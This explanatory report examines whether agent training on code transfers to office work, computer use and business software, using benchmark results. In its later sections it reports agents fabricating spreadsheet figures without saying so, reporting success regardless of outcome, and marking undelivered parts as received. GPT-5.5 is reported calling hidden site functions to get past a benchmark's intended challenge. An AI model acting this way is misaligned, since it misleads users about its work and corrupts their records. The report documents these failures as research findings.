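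With only four environments, several other differences could explain the ranking, so Liu and colleagues tested one suspected cause. They added irrelevant details to what the agent read, such as the colour of a wall or the text of a shopping page on a monitor. This raised average success in the untrained environments by 5.7 to 42.5 percent in relative terms. Most scores were still below the starting model's, so the change mainly reduced the losses from training.

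Training agents to imitate examples before reinforcement learning helped preserve their performance in the environments those examples covered. After Sokoban training, WebShop success fell by 56 percent of its starting level without the imitation stage and by 11 percent with it. Performance in Sokoban, which the examples didn't cover, became more vulnerable to such losses. A developer that includes some examples from every domain before training heavily on code might therefore preserve skills that heavy code training alone would damage.

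If transfer depends on reading and planning demands, software should be a fairly good training ground, because a repository contains a lot to read and many repairs take a long series of steps. But that prediction extrapolates from a pattern in four small text worlds, and the experiment didn't include software.

### The office-work experiment

Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI got a much more encouraging result by training on a broader set of tasks. They started with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them at a time. The training set contained 363 office tasks in 27 categories, including spreadsheets, slides, scheduling, web research and file management. Successful runs typically took 30 to 40 turns with tools. A program checked the final result of each task against several criteria.

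The training had two stages:

1. A stronger model, Kimi K2.6, attempted the office tasks, and the researchers kept 3,000 runs that scored above 0.9 out of 1. The Qwen model learned to imitate these runs, because without this preparation it rarely completed enough of a task to earn a useful reward.
2. The model then attempted each task eight times per round of reinforcement learning. Its reward was the share of criteria it met, so partly successful attempts also provided a training signal.

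The researchers held back 40 office tasks for testing and also used three outside benchmarks. All scores below count only full passes on a single attempt.

| Test | What it covers | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | Work like the training tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
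| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing code repositories | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |

The training set contained no software-engineering tasks, so the last gain is evidence of training transfer. Chance variation among the benchmark's tasks is unlikely to explain it. The scores correspond to about 150 successes on 731 repository tasks before training and 192 after. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original solved. If training had made no difference, a split this uneven would be very rare.

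The held-out result is less precise because it reflects an increase from 4 solved tasks to 11. Ritchie and colleagues also count 12 newly solved tasks in that set, which is inconsistent with a final total of 11.

The trained model also behaved differently in code repositories. It ran a formal test suite in 73.3 percent of attempts, up from 37.5 percent, and ran its first test earlier. It continued editing after a passing test in 12.9 percent of attempts, up from 5.9 percent, which suggests that it used tests more often to check intermediate work. It also reread less, with the share of retrieved text it had already seen in the same attempt falling from 22.5 to 14.3 percent. Its average repair added 112 lines, down from 416. Smaller repairs aren't always better, but together these changes suggest that the model worked more methodically.

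The source of that improvement is less clear. Kimi K2.6's developers presumably trained it heavily on code, and it may have applied habits from that training to the office tasks. The Qwen model could then have learned to check its work by imitating Kimi, even if office practice alone would never have taught it to. Habits would still have transferred between domains, but some might have originated in software. Testing a copy that received only the imitation stage would help separate the effects of imitation and practice, but the experiment compares only the original model with the final one.

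Surge AI also didn't train a copy of the model on software with the same budget. That training might have added 7 points on SWE-Bench Pro or 30, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio from the 5.8-point gain. All the results come from one training run on one model, and another run might have produced a much smaller gain. Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits if customers believe that training on office tasks also improves coding. The company reports similar gains on unfamiliar tool-use benchmarks after training a different model in CoreCraft, its simulated business. This makes the general pattern more credible, but it isn't an independent replication.

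Even a perfect version of this experiment would test transfer in the opposite direction from the main question. Ritchie and colleagues think the training strengthened goal-directed execution, the ability to stay on track. If that ability is general, it should carry over in both directions. But the experiment with mathematics and conversation shows that the amount of transfer can depend on the direction. Software practice may help office work less than office practice helps software work if it mainly teaches an agent to run test suites.

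### Training on software and testing elsewhere

Few published experiments train an agent only on software and then test it on web, office or computer-use tasks. The clearest result comes from *SkyRL-Agent* (2025), a paper on a system for training agents. Its developers expected that an agent that learned to inspect, edit and test real code would also improve at other tasks that use tools. They trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on software tasks alone, without having it imitate a stronger model.

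| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in repositories | 500 | 24.4% | 39.4% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 80 | 13.75% | 16.25% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Searching documents to answer questions | 830 | 18.1% | 19.4% |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | 812 | 15.8% | 17.0% |

The model gained 15 points on software and 1.2 to 2.5 points on the three other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the gain amounts to two tasks. If the results before and after training were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench, 1.9 on BrowseComp-Plus and 1.8 on WebArena, so each gain is smaller than its standard error. The true uncertainty could be lower because the model attempted the same tasks both times. The gains on all three benchmarks are slight evidence of real transfer, but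 any effect on web tasks was probably small compared with the gain in software.

Some habits carried over. During the software training, the agent gradually made more searches and took more turns per task. After this training, its average number of turns on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 3.7 to 4.6, but its accuracy barely changed.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) offers similar evidence from a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek tested models on Tau2Bench, which simulates customer service, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which test agents' use of outside tools and services. Reinforcement learning on code and search alone did not improve scores on these benchmarks, while reinforcement learning on artificially generated tasks for general agents improved them substantially.

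This comparison comes fairly close to testing whether coding practice is enough, but the code and search training was done on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an earlier release, and the general-task training on a later checkpoint. Other differences between the two models could have affected the result. The general tasks may also have resembled the benchmarks more closely than code did, which would explain part of their advantage.

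In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi reports the opposite. It says that training a 309-billion-parameter model on about 120,000 coding environments also improved the model's performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The company concludes that agent training develops broadly transferable problem-solving skills. The amount of practice could explain why this result differs from the small gains in *SkyRL-Agent*, whose training set contained about 4,500 tasks. But before reinforcement learning began, Xiaomi's model had already learned from millions of examples that included conversation, reasoning and agent tasks. Coding practice may have made the model better at using skills it learned from those examples, and might not teach those skills to a model that lacked them.

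Xiaomi prepared 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 tasks for general agents alongside its coding tasks, rather than relying on transfer from code. It also trained separate specialist models for search, coding, tool use and mathematics, then taught their skills to a single model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* justifies this arrangement partly by a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. Transfer from code could exist but be too weak to replace dedicated training.

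These reports are compatible with the idea that the variety of training tasks matters more than their subject. Training on Surge AI's tasks, which covered 27 kinds of office work, improved performance on software tasks, while training on a narrow set of software tasks did little for web tasks. But the experiments also differ in their models, training methods and budgets. To test the idea, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same number of tasks and change only how varied the tasks were.

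### Small models and frontier training

Most of the controlled experiments use models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, because training larger ones repeatedly is expensive. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that companies often deploy models that are orders of magnitude larger than theirs. Results from small models could overstate or understate transfer in larger ones.

These experiments may understate transfer. A small model has less capacity to learn new behaviours without disrupting old ones, which could explain some of the losses in the four text environments. Academic researchers also tend to train on one kind of task at a time, while frontier developers mix many. If Amodei is right that reinforcement learning generalises only once the training is broad enough, experiments with a few thousand similar tasks would not show this transfer.

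Results from small models may also overstate how much training transfers between domains. A small model often fails for reasons that almost any practice can fix, such as stopping too early or giving its answer in the wrong form. Developers of frontier models have usually fixed those faults already, so more coding practice would bring fewer easy improvements in other domains. The 24-point gains on HumanEval after training on mathematics or conversation are therefore a poor guide to what more coding practice would do for a model such as Claude Fable 5.

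DeepSeek and Xiaomi reached different conclusions with models of several hundred billion parameters, so model size alone doesn't determine whether training in one domain helps in another. Repeating the small experiments on a finished frontier model wouldn't be enough to answer the question, because the model has already been trained on code, spreadsheets, websites and much else. To find out how it would have handled office work after training on software alone, a developer would have to copy the model before those stages and train the copies separately.

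## Computer use through graphical interfaces as a test of transfer

Computer use offers a rougher test that needs no new training runs. In 2025, agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating ordinary programs than for writing code, by METR's estimate. By mid-2026, the best agents had passed the human score on the leading test of desktop tasks. That improvement could be delayed transfer, with skills that models learned partly from code beginning to work in graphical interfaces too. Developers could also have produced it directly by training models to operate interfaces.

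### What a screen demands that a terminal does not

A computer-use agent works in a loop. The harness takes a screenshot and gives it to the model, which works out what it shows and returns an action, such as a click 840 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 515 from the top. The harness carries out the action, waits for the program to respond and takes a new screenshot. According to Epoch AI's review of OSWorld, the best-known test of this kind, models write their actions as Python code for pyautogui, a package that controls the mouse and keyboard, so even a click is a line of code, though a very simple one.

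A coding agent's loop is similar, but text makes several things easier. A command names the file it acts on, whereas a click has only coordinates, so an agent that has chosen the right button can still hit the one beside it. A screenshot may also show only half of a spreadsheet, or one window may cover a warning in another, and the agent has to scroll or click to see the rest. A failed command usually prints an error message, but a missed click often does nothing, and the agent has to notice this from the next screenshot.

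Agents also struggle with timing, because a screen can change while the model is thinking. One task in *OSWorld 2.0*, a harder successor to the benchmark (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), uses a hotel-booking site with a moving pop-up advertisement. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot and clicks it, but the pop-up has already moved. More careful reasoning doesn't help, because it gives the pop-up more time to move.

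### From 12 percent to 83.5 percent on OSWorld

The original *OSWorld* has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, and most evaluators run 361 of them, leaving out eight that need Google Drive. An agent might have to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation or fill the background of an image with green. About 8 percent of the tasks are impossible, and the agent should say so. Epoch AI cites a count by Abhyankar and colleagues in which the median task needs only six clicks, keystrokes or text entries.

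When the benchmark came out in April 2024, people completed 72.36 percent of the tasks and the best agent completed 12.24 percent, according to systems-analysis.ru. The benchmark's developers attributed the agents' failures to frequent misplaced clicks, poor knowledge of the software, weak planning and trouble recovering from errors.

On tasks this short, more accurate clicking alone could raise scores a great deal. If an agent never recovers from a mistake and each action succeeds 85 percent of the time, it completes 38 percent of six-action tasks. At 98 percent per action, it completes 89 percent of them without planning any better, but it would still fail almost every 300-action task.

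Early gains were small, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 14.9 percent using only screenshots, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. In July 2025, after a major repair described in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the benchmark's developers at the University of Hong Kong retested current systems. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9 percent, and CoACT-1, a system that puts an elaborate harness around existing models, scored 60.8 percent. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 matched human performance at 72.7 percent, a score reported by Anthropic and listed by LLM Stats. By June, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5 percent.

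Some of this rise came from changes to the test. About ten people spent two months fixing some 300 problems, such as websites that had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors. XLANG Lab says it mostly adjusted the grading and rewrote instructions only when it had to, but Epoch AI found changes to most of the instructions, and to another 10 percent since then. Repairing impossible tasks makes later models look better. But the repairs can't account for most of the improvement, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 40 points apart on the repaired version.

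The human score of 72 percent is also a weak basis for comparison. The test takers were college students who worked on the tasks before the repair, and some probably had to learn programs such as the image editor GIMP during the test. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the current tasks still have serious errors. In one, the grader accepts a car rental only if pickup and return are at noon, although the instruction gives no time of day. An agent that beats the human score is therefore not necessarily better with a computer than an experienced office worker.

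### How much of OSWorld is coding

Epoch AI also examined how many OSWorld tasks require a graphical interface. One of its researchers classified every task, and a second checked a random sample. About 15 percent needed only a terminal. One such task is to install an extension in a code editor, which takes a single command. In another 30 percent, the agent could replace much of the clicking with a script. For example, to fill each blank spreadsheet cell with the value above it, the agent must find out which spreadsheet is open, but a few lines of Python can do the rest. OSWorld grades only the final state of the machine, so the script gets full credit.

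Agents do take these shortcuts. Epoch AI found that systems with a tool for running code scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than those limited to the interface. Even without such a tool, Claude Sonnet 4 downloaded and used a Python package for editing spreadsheets.

The benchmark therefore tests both interface skill and coding skill, and an agent can score higher by improving only at coding. But coding can't explain all of the recent scores. An agent that solved every task in Epoch AI's two groups and no others would score about 45 percent, roughly what Claude Sonnet 4 scored in July 2025. To reach 83.5 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 must also have solved at least 70 percent of the tasks outside those groups, where scripts are of little use. Later repairs may have changed these proportions a little, but agents have clearly become much better at operating interfaces.

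Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a vendor's copy of the official results from August 2026, points to the same conclusion. Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0 percent without a separate channel for running code, against 90.2 percent for the best system of any kind. The comparison is imperfect because an agent can still use the mouse to open a terminal on the desktop and type commands.

Extra tools don't help every model. A variant of the benchmark adds ready-made functions that an agent can call instead of clicking. The *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 43.3 percent with these functions in 50 steps. The model scored 43.9 percent without them on the ordinary version. The two sets of tasks may differ slightly, but the model apparently gained little from the functions.

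### Longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as tasks in the original OSWorld. Yuan and colleagues copied 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, to control what each contained. Agents get up to 500 steps. The grader checks an average of 27 points per task, mostly with programs, and a model judge contributes about 12 percent of the total score.

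One task is an expense claim for a conference trip. The agent has to read the employer's rules, find receipts in an inbox, match them to bank charges, and look up the traveller's employee number, which appears only in an old claim. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the agent took 493 steps across five applications and earned 76 percent of the credit. It submitted the form with the required documents attached, but it got a detail of the daily allowances wrong and the documents lacked a few images.

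Some tasks change while the agent works. In a purchasing task, a manager posts budget rules in a chat channel, then allows an exception, and later doubles the limit on hardware to $2,000 and names a different supplier. An agent that reads the channel only once will fill in the form according to outdated rules. In other tasks, the agent has to realise that it should stop and ask the user. In one, a student's visa application needs proof of $18,000, but the bank certificate shows $12,000. A language model plays the student and answers the agent's questions.

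The table shows the launch results at 500 steps. Some agents could take several actions before the next screenshot, and others only one.

| Model | Actions per step | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76 |
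| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% | $4 |

With only 108 tasks, each of the higher completion rates has a sampling error of three to four points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Their partial scores are close. Claude Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5, but on the tasks each failed to complete, GPT-5.5 earned more of the credit on average, about 42 percent compared with about 38 percent for Opus.

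Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the lost credit. In the visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the missing $6,000, asked for a new certificate and submitted a correct application, but lost points because of how the grader compared the answers. In 31 to 43 percent of runs, depending on the model, reviewers saw signs that the environment or the grading might have contributed to the failure.

Full completion was lowest on the longest tasks.

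| Time a person needs | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A single task changes these figures by four to six percentage points, and an agent with a true success rate of 16 percent would still fail all 17 of the longest tasks about one time in twenty. The step limit probably did not cause GPT-5.5's decline, since that model ran short of steps or time in only one run, compared with 26 for Claude Opus 4.7.

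Short tasks were often hard as well. Yuan and colleagues called a task easy for people if it took under 30 minutes, and easy for agents if five models averaged more than 70 percent of the credit. Their percentages imply that nine tasks were easy for people, and that one of these was easy for agents and four were hard for agents. They conclude that the link between task length and success in METR's software tests carries over only partly to computer use. Nine tasks is a very small sample, but the conclusion is plausible because closing a moving pop-up, for example, takes a person seconds and can stop an agent completely.

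### Scores since the launch

Within months, developers announced much higher figures, most of them partial scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The times come from simulations. The leaderboard maintainer Steel notes that Astra's figure is a partial score on the subset of tasks that run offline. That score can't be compared with the 20.6 percent of tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 completed in full, or with the 83.5 percent on the old benchmark.

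Full completion has risen more slowly. Steel's best comparable figure is 32.0 percent, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7 percent of tasks and has a partial score of 77.9 percent, but its tasks and grading were modified. Simular's agent Sai completed 28.25 percent and has a partial score of 73.0 percent, almost the same as Astra's. Small gaps between rows of the leaderboard mean little because different rows use different releases of the benchmark. Epoch AI charts full completion for this benchmark and also records the partial score.

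### Why agents failed

Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents failed mainly because they forgot constraints from the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. Trouble operating an interface or writing code was not the main cause. No model spent more than 7 percent of its effort on noticing and repairing its own mistakes. In the expense claim, the agent read the rules and checked the charges against the bank, but lost track of details as it moved between applications.

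Agents still often had trouble with the interface. The researchers had GPT-5.5 label the problems in each run, and people checked the labels. Claude Opus 4.7 misread the screen or misjudged a position in 46 percent of its runs, and MiniMax M3 did so in 61 percent. GPT-5.5 did so in 20 percent, partly because it used the interface much less. The labels overlap and don't identify what caused a failure, so an agent may have misread the screen, recovered, and then failed for another reason. For every model, more than 84 percent of runs ended with an error in the final result, but this describes the failure more than it explains it.

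The conclusion is therefore a little too strong for Claude Opus 4.7 and much too strong for MiniMax M3, but it fits GPT-5.5 better. Many of the remaining errors look like those Ritchie and colleagues found in both office and software runs, where a model dropped a requirement halfway through or never checked whether it had read the whole file.

### Code and clicks in the same task

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned almost the same partial score on OSWorld 2.0 in very different ways. GPT-5.5 devoted 78 percent of its effort to code, files and direct calls to the software behind the screen, and relied mainly on them in 71 percent of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37 percent of its effort on code and 37 percent on the interface. It relied mainly on code in 14 percent of tasks, mainly on the interface in 27 percent, and on a mixture in 47 percent. An OSWorld 2.0 score is therefore a very limited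 measure of how well an agent uses a graphical interface.

Writing code sometimes let an agent avoid the difficulty that a task was meant to test. In one task, the agent has to play a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, which requires quick reactions to a moving picture. GPT-5.5 passed by inserting a script into the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys. In one run of the hotel task, after repeated trouble with the moving pop-up, it searched the site's code for hidden functions, called them directly and got full marks. Of the six tasks with a screen that changes in this way, GPT-5.5 completed half and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed none, but the difference is partly due to GPT-5.5 using code to get around the screen.

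The same habit also caused failures. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the file underlying the spreadsheet and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.7 relied more on the program's visible interface and kept the row, but missed an approval that arrived late.

Testing agents without a terminal would show how much of these scores depends on code. The test would also have to block scripts inside the browser, since GPT-5.5 ran some there. Nobody seems to have published such a test for either benchmark.

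### What the catch-up shows

The case for late transfer rests on models that improved at computer use without specific training for it. In July 2025, XLANG Lab compared one such model, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, with the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored about 5 percent, and o3 scored between 9.1 and 23.0 percent depending on how many steps it could take. Inside a harness called Agent S2.5, o3 reached 56.0 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model, also scored higher than UI-TARS, a specialist model from ByteDance that reached 40.0 percent. XLANG Lab suggests that better general training can improve computer use even when it wasn't designed to. However, these results don't isolate the effect of coding practice, because o3 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways.

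Evidence for targeted training is more direct. XLANG Lab examined UI-TARS and OpenCUA, then the most successful models with published technical details, and attributed their success mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers, the kind of data Patel had said developers lacked. A small specialized model can also outscore a much larger general one. In Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, GUI-OWL-1.5, which is built to operate interfaces and has about 8 billion parameters, scored 52.3 percent, while the general model Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion, scored 38.1 percent. Qwen 3.5, a newer general model with 9 billion parameters, scored 41.8 percent, so age explains part of the gap.

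Training on one desktop operating system transfers only partly to another. Epoch AI cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (not the team that matched benchmarks to occupations) in which adding data from a second operating system improved a model's results on the first. But a model trained on only one system did worse on the other than a model trained on that other system. So skill at a command line is unlikely to transfer completely to either desktop.

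Other results also suggest that computer use does not simply improve along with coding. GPT-5.3-Codex gained far more at computer use than at repairing repositories, which is hard to explain if better coding was driving the gains in computer use. In *SkyRL-Agent*, a fairly small model trained only on software tasks barely improved on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of everyday websites.

Large gaps between strong models would also suggest targeted training, but they are difficult to measure. Wizwand lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 66.3 percent, Gemini 3 Pro at 20.7 percent and GPT-5.2 at 8.6 percent. However, OpenAI reported 37.9 percent for GPT-5.2, more than four times the figure Wizwand lists. The two low figures apparently come from someone's in-house tests, and a harness poorly suited to those models could explain much of the difference.

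Developers can use both routes, and their spending on imitation websites and office programs shows that they do. Because agents get so much practice on screens, the rise in scores on the original OSWorld is poor evidence that coding skill transferred to interfaces by itself. Most of the rise could have come from a combination of more accurate clicking, which developers can train directly, and scripts that replace clicking.

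OSWorld 2.0 is more informative about transfer because success depends less on clicking. If models had learned from software to keep track of a goal through any long task, an agent that can handle a day of programming should manage a two-hour expense claim. When the benchmark launched, most agents couldn't. But the software tests used to show that agents can program for that long have no manager who changes the budget halfway through and no customer to question, and a code repository keeps a record of the work that an agent can reread. The agents may have failed at the claim because their skill didn't transfer from code, or because they would also lose track of a software project whose requirements kept changing.

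## Writing code as a way of doing other work

An agent that writes a script to get past a moving pop-up is using its coding skill on a task that isn't about software. This instrumental transfer works only if programs can do most of the task and the agent notices when a program runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

### How a coding agent fills an order

Companies use the business program Odoo to record their sales, purchases, stock and production. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) presents 300 tasks built in Odoo, and one of the easiest shows how a coding agent works. A company has promised 32 office panels to four customers within six to eight days. It has 27 in stock and can't make more. Any panels it buys must earn a margin of at least 28.7 percent at the selling price of $442.85.

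The agent first runs a script that looks up the stock and the suppliers' offers.

| Offer | Delivery | Quantity | Price per panel | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk container | 18 days | 18 to 31 | $143.53 | Too late |
| Scheduled freight | 12 days | 9 to 16 | $253.30 | Too late |
| Priority | 6 days | 11 to 31 | $278.72 | None |
| Express | 3 days | 3 to 31 | $380.63 | Margin of only 14 percent |

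The agent therefore has to buy 11 panels from the priority supplier, although it is only five short. It runs a second script that creates and confirms four sales orders and one purchase order, and notes on the purchase order which customers the panels are for. If the script misspells a field name, Odoo returns an error message and the agent corrects the script. But Odoo would probably accept an order for the cheapest panels without warning, even though they would arrive ten days after the last deadline.

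### Code instead of fixed tool calls

An agent can act by calling fixed tools that developers provide or by writing code. A banking agent might have one tool that reads a balance and another that transfers money. To call a tool, the agent writes the tool's name and the necessary details in JSON, a standard text format for data. Checking 40 accounts this way takes 40 calls, whereas a short program can loop through all of them and act on those with balances below a limit.

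*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared tool calls written as code (CodeAct) with calls written as JSON or plain text on 17 models. When a task needed only one call, code was the best format for eight of the models. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, in areas such as finance and travel planning, code was best or joint best for 12. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 percent of these tasks with code and 53.7 percent with the next best format, and it needed about two fewer turns with code. No open model solved more than 16 percent in any format, so the evidence for code comes mainly from a few strong models.

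Wang and colleagues also trained two small open models on 7,000 examples of acting through code, mixed with ordinary conversations. The models improved on unfamiliar agent tasks, even when they had to act through text. This is also some evidence of training transfer, but the examples included looking up facts and planning for robots, so it doesn't show what training on software tasks alone would do.

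Smolagents and Open Interpreter also have agents act through code, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists both alongside CodeAct. Anthropic and OpenAI have extended the idea from single tool calls to whole jobs by offering their coding tools for general work.

Not all newer models benefit from code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen et al., 2026) retested 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 tool-calling tasks. Eleven did at least as well with code as with JSON, but the average across all 14 was slightly lower with code (77.0 percent) than with JSON (78.6 percent). The three exceptions (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini) often wrote the symbols for a line break instead of starting a new line, so their longer scripts crashed. Without those three, the averages are 82.3 percent for code and 78.0 percent for JSON. Two GPT-5.6 models gained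 the most from code, 10.6 points each, but they had scored lower than GPT-4o with JSON, and their scores with code were only slightly higher than GPT-4o's score with JSON.

Code had a clearer advantage on long or repetitive jobs. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call when a task needed up to 70 at once, but it never completed a set of 100. It did complete sets of 100 with code, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed them with either format. The functions in these tests only returned the model's inputs, so the tests measured whether a model could write correct calls, not whether it could use the results.

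Agents that already have a command line gain little from being restricted to running code. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) restricted Claude Code and Codex in this way. Patel and colleagues report that this changed pass rates on coding tasks by less than 3 points.

### People and agents on the same tasks

Given a choice, agents write code for almost everything. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared four agent set-ups with 48 experienced freelancers, three per task, on the same 16 tasks. The set-ups were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the coding agent OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks included matching invoices, analysing attendance records, writing a job description and designing a company's web page. They covered skills common to 287 computer-based occupations but left out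 communication and decision-making, where code is least likely to help.

People and agents mostly followed the same broad steps but used different tools. People made slides in PowerPoint and analysed data in Excel, while agents used code in 93.8 percent of cases. At least some of the exceptions were OpenHands runs that got stuck looking for files. Agents also used code for visual work, such as designing the web page, which one agent drew with a Python image library and another wrote in HTML. At a finer level of detail, 34.9 percent of steps matched when agents were compared with people who used code, and 7.1 percent when they were compared with people who didn't. All the agents could also click and type, but the test machines came with programming tools ready to use.

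On tasks that both agents and freelancers completed, the agents took 88.3 percent less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower, so someone has to check their work. With the more expensive agent, the saving disappears once checking and repairs reach $22.40 per task. Some freelancers' experience suggests these costs can be high. Those who handed whole tasks to AI tools worked 17.7 percent more slowly than those who used none, partly because they spent time checking and correcting the results. Another reason may be that less skilled workers were more likely to hand over whole tasks. Freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24.3 percent faster than those who used none.

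Some of the agents' failures were hard to spot. One agent had to enter the amounts from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers without saying so. Another couldn't extract figures from the annual reports a user had supplied, and searched for reports online instead. This substitution did little harm with public documents, but it could put the wrong data into an analysis of a company's private files.

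Working through code also means that an agent doesn't automatically see the results of its changes. A person building a slide by hand sees each change as she makes it, but an agent that generates the slide with a program has to open the file to find out that the title runs off the edge.

The quality and fabrication figures are probably out of date, because they come from older models and newer ones read images and screens much better. The preference for code remains in at least some newer models. GPT-5.5, for example, relied mainly on code in most of the long desktop workflows described above.

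### Orders, purchasing and staffing in Odoo

Ivanov and colleagues tested whether a coding agent could run a company's routine business using only a command line. They built a fictional company in Odoo and gave the agent a database login and short examples of five kinds of record, but no manual, so it had to work out the rest by running queries. The 20 scenarios covered customer orders, purchasing, production and staff matters such as leave. A program then checked the database to see whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, linked the records correctly and followed company policy.

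With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent reliably scored above 80 percent on ten easy scenarios, such as choosing the cheapest vendor for one or two customers. This is strong evidence that coding skill can let an agent use unfamiliar business software without special tools. As the scenarios grew to five or more decisions and constraints, the agent's plans first worked but cost too much, and then broke the constraints. GPT-5's plans were as good as Claude's or better, but it made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo and scored lower overall. Business planning and skill with the software therefore varied somewhat independently.

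One policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The agent understood the policy and its code ran without errors, but the script selected vendors whose names contained words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" instead of using Odoo's field for each vendor's country. This script would accept a Norwegian company called Northern Timber and reject an Ohio company called Smith & Sons.

Other failures started with a mistaken belief about the company. The agent had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage, and it assumed they were in a fridge. It searched the database for a fridge, found none, and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. In a leave request, it ignored a policy that days off had to be consecutive. It almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the task correctly.

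Twenty scenarios and two models from 2025 can't establish how often such failures happen. Rana and Ivanov, two of the researchers behind the first study, collected much more data by testing newer models on 300 tasks, though this is a follow-up rather than an independent replication. They interviewed ten specialists in business software, turned the specialists' descriptions into mathematical constraints, and used a solver to calculate the best possible result for each task. The table gives results as shares of each model's 1,500 attempts, five per task.

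| Model | All rules met, using code | Best possible result, using code | All rules met, using a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 36.5% | 12.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 45.7% | 30.6% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.5% | 27.6% | 40.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.4% | 8.9% | 1.7% |

Performance again fell as tasks became more complex. Given five attempts at each task, coding agents solved 70.5 percent of the easy tasks at least once, but only 22.3 percent of the hard ones. Their main difficulty was keeping to all the rules. When they did, they usually also found a nearly optimal plan, scoring 93.4 out of 100 on average, though the tasks where they managed this were probably the easier ones.

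The most common mistake coding agents made was getting the timing wrong, in 68.9 percent of their failed attempts. In one attempt, GLM-5.1 correctly calculated that the company needed to make 64 units, then scheduled production before the parts could arrive. It got around the problem by marking the parts as received, which in a real factory would have left the database showing parts that nobody had delivered.

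Using code made a large difference to GPT-5.5. It made hardly any to Claude Opus 4.7, except that the cost per task was $5.37 with code and $76.88 in the browser. The comparison combines two advantages of code, acting through it and planning with it, because an agent limited to the browser also couldn't write a script to work out the best plan.

### When a wrong decision raises no error

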